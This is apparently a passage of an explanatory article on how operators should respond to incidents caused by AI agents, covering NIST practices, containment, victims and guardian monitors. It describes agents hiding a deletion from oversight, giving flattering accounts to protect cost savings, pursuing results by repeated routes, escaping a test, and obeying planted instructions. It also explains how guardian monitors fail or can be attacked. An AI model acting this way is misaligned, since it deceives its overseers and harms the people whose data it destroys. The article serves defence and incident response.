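- They should have policies for shutting agents down when monitors fail or show signs of tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.
- After an incident during training, they should recover in ways that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect in future.

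National Law Review adds that operators should preserve tamper-resistant logs, along with the actions and tool calls their systems rejected. Rejected actions are especially useful for establishing a cause. One rejected deletion might be a mistake, but several rejected attempts by different routes suggest that the agent was pursuing a result, either for itself or for someone who had hijacked it.

The practices may also apply to businesses that deploy highly capable agents, but a business that rents access to a model can't follow all of them because it has no weights to preserve. It would depend on the developer to preserve them, so its contract should require this before an incident occurs.

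NIST is also revising its general guidance on incident response. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 participants. The meeting covered both attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. According to MeriTalk, NIST is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems and possibly a second for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. The second part would mix roles again, because it would cover both people who misuse AI systems for their own aims and malfunctions that serve no one's aims.

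Containment also needs to change. Security teams often isolate an infected computer from the network, but an agent may have access to many connected services. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants therefore discussed containing an agent through its authorisations and revoking its credentials. An agent with its own identity is much easier to contain this way.

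### What the practices offer victims

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (2026), Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, warns that the October practices leave victims of an incident dangerously exposed.

Under the practices, operators should set up a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents. They should also notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if the agent only used those systems to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with the victims' response teams.

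The criticism is fair in that all this help depends on the operator, who has to notice the incident, work out whom it affected and choose to follow a voluntary document. Hugging Face, for example, learned whose agents had attacked it only when OpenAI came forward. A victim in this position can't stop the agent, read its prompt or check whether copies of it are still running elsewhere.

A document for AI developers need not repeat the general guidance on first response to an intrusion, since a victim has to preserve logs and replace stolen credentials no matter who broke in. But that guidance is written for cases where the police may eventually find a criminal. When the intruder is an agent that escaped from a test, the quickest way to end the attack is to reach the developer, and a reporting channel is useful only to a victim who knows which developer to contact.

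### Guardian agents

An agent can issue more commands than a person could review, so some defences rely on a second AI system. The Agent Control Standard, a specification donated to OWASP, uses "guardian agents" to enforce policy on other agents. The May guide suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run. It recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions and that a person also approve high-stakes ones.

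A guardian, like the models Google uses to review an agent's plan, can judge situations that no rule covers, such as a storage agent shortening the retention period for backups instead of deleting them.

The main objection to an AI guardian is that it may share the failures of the agent it guards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the storage agent proposes a harmful deletion on one night in 100, and that the guardian approves 5% of harmful proposals. If the two fail independently, a harmful deletion gets through on one night in 2,000. But if the guardian runs on the same model and also treats old backups as waste, it may approve nearly every such proposal, leaving the rate close to one night in 100. A guardian that reads the same document as the agent may also follow the planted instruction.

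Using a different model as the guardian reduces this problem. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* reports that the October practices recommend several monitoring models, ideally from different families, to check one another. Models from different families can still make the same mistakes, so an operator would have to test the guardian on the cases the agent gets wrong. An average score is less informative because it may mostly reflect cases that are easy for both models.

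A guardian can also become a target. According to National Law Review, operators following the October practices should treat a monitored model's output as if it might contain an attack on the monitor. They should also keep agents away from monitoring processes and logs, and test the monitors by attacking them.

A shared failure matters more if the guardian's approval replaces a person's, because the company then loses a safeguard it used to have. If the guardian can only block actions, its failures leave the company no worse protected than before, though it can block legitimate work by mistake. Steps that can't be undone, such as destroying the last backup, are safer under a fixed rule or a human decision, with the guardian as an additional check.

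### Does the cause matter if containment always helps?

The strongest practical argument against sorting incidents by role is that in every case responders must first stop the agent, revoke its credentials and save the logs. The article that Lebanon24 summarises objects to the October definition on these grounds. It says that an agent's intent is often unknown during an incident, whereas investigators have its identity, its permissions and a record of its actions. It concludes that responders should first ask whose credentials the intruder used. This advice suits BeyondTrust, which sells identity security, but it is sound for the first hour of an incident.

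Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable makes a related argument in TechRadar's *Calling an AI agent “rogue” is a dangerous way of deflecting blame*. He says the label draws attention away from strict permissions and network sandboxing. In his view, an agent that behaves unpredictably is almost always doing what it was optimised to do, by a shortcut its developers failed to anticipate. This describes the cost-cutting agent well, but it also helps to explain why the cause matters after containment. An agent that takes shortcuts to its objective will probably look for another when it restarts.

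The cause affects at least three decisions that responders face once the agent has stopped.

| Version | Does removing injected text end the incident? | Which other copies are suspect? | Can investigators trust the agent's own account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Poisoned model | No. The fault is in the model. | All copies of the model | No. The poisoning may affect the account too. |
| (b) Planted instruction | Yes, unless the text has reached the agent's memory or other agents | Those that read the document or took instructions from the agent | Not while the text still influences it |
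| (c) Misread request | There is none. The agent needs a clear explanation. | Those with the same request and the same rights | As a clue, though the agent may invent a reason |
| (d) Cost-cutting | There is none. The agent needs a better objective. | Those with the same objective, and perhaps all copies of the model | Only with independent evidence, because a favourable account may protect the savings |

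Removing the injected text is enough in version (b), where the company can delete the document, clear the agent's memory and put the agent back to work. In version (d), the same clean-up would leave the cost target in place, and the backups would be in danger again on the agent's first night back. A company may be tempted to assume the clean-up will work in both cases because it is the cheapest remedy.

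How much of the business has to stop depends on whether other copies of the agent are affected. The October practices recommend investigating similar agents and pausing them where necessary. If a company runs 50 copies of the storage agent and one reads a malicious document, it may be able to restart the other 49 once it confirms that none of them received the text. If the model is poisoned, all 50 have to stay off until the company replaces it.

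How much investigators can trust the agent's account affects how they investigate. An agent that misread a request may be able to point to the phrase that confused it, which would save them hours. They can't rely on an agent to explain a deletion it hid to avoid interference. The October practices call for people to verify the key facts. They also recommend cross-checks by models from outside the agent's family.

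Responders often won't know the cause when they must decide. They can start with the most cautious answer in each column, keeping every copy off and checking the agent's statements against logs it couldn't change, and relax these measures as evidence comes in. Repeated trials on a copy of the storage system can supply some of that evidence. If the agent deletes the copied backups only in runs with the suspect document, the document is the likely cause. A single trial is weak evidence of the cause because, according to ExecutiveGov's account of the NIST workshop, AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions.

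The cause of an incident also affects which checks operators need before restarting the agent. National Law Review says operators should verify that their strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay may be enough if the agent misread a request. A self-directed agent may take a different route next time, so operators should also test whether it still has a reason to look for one.
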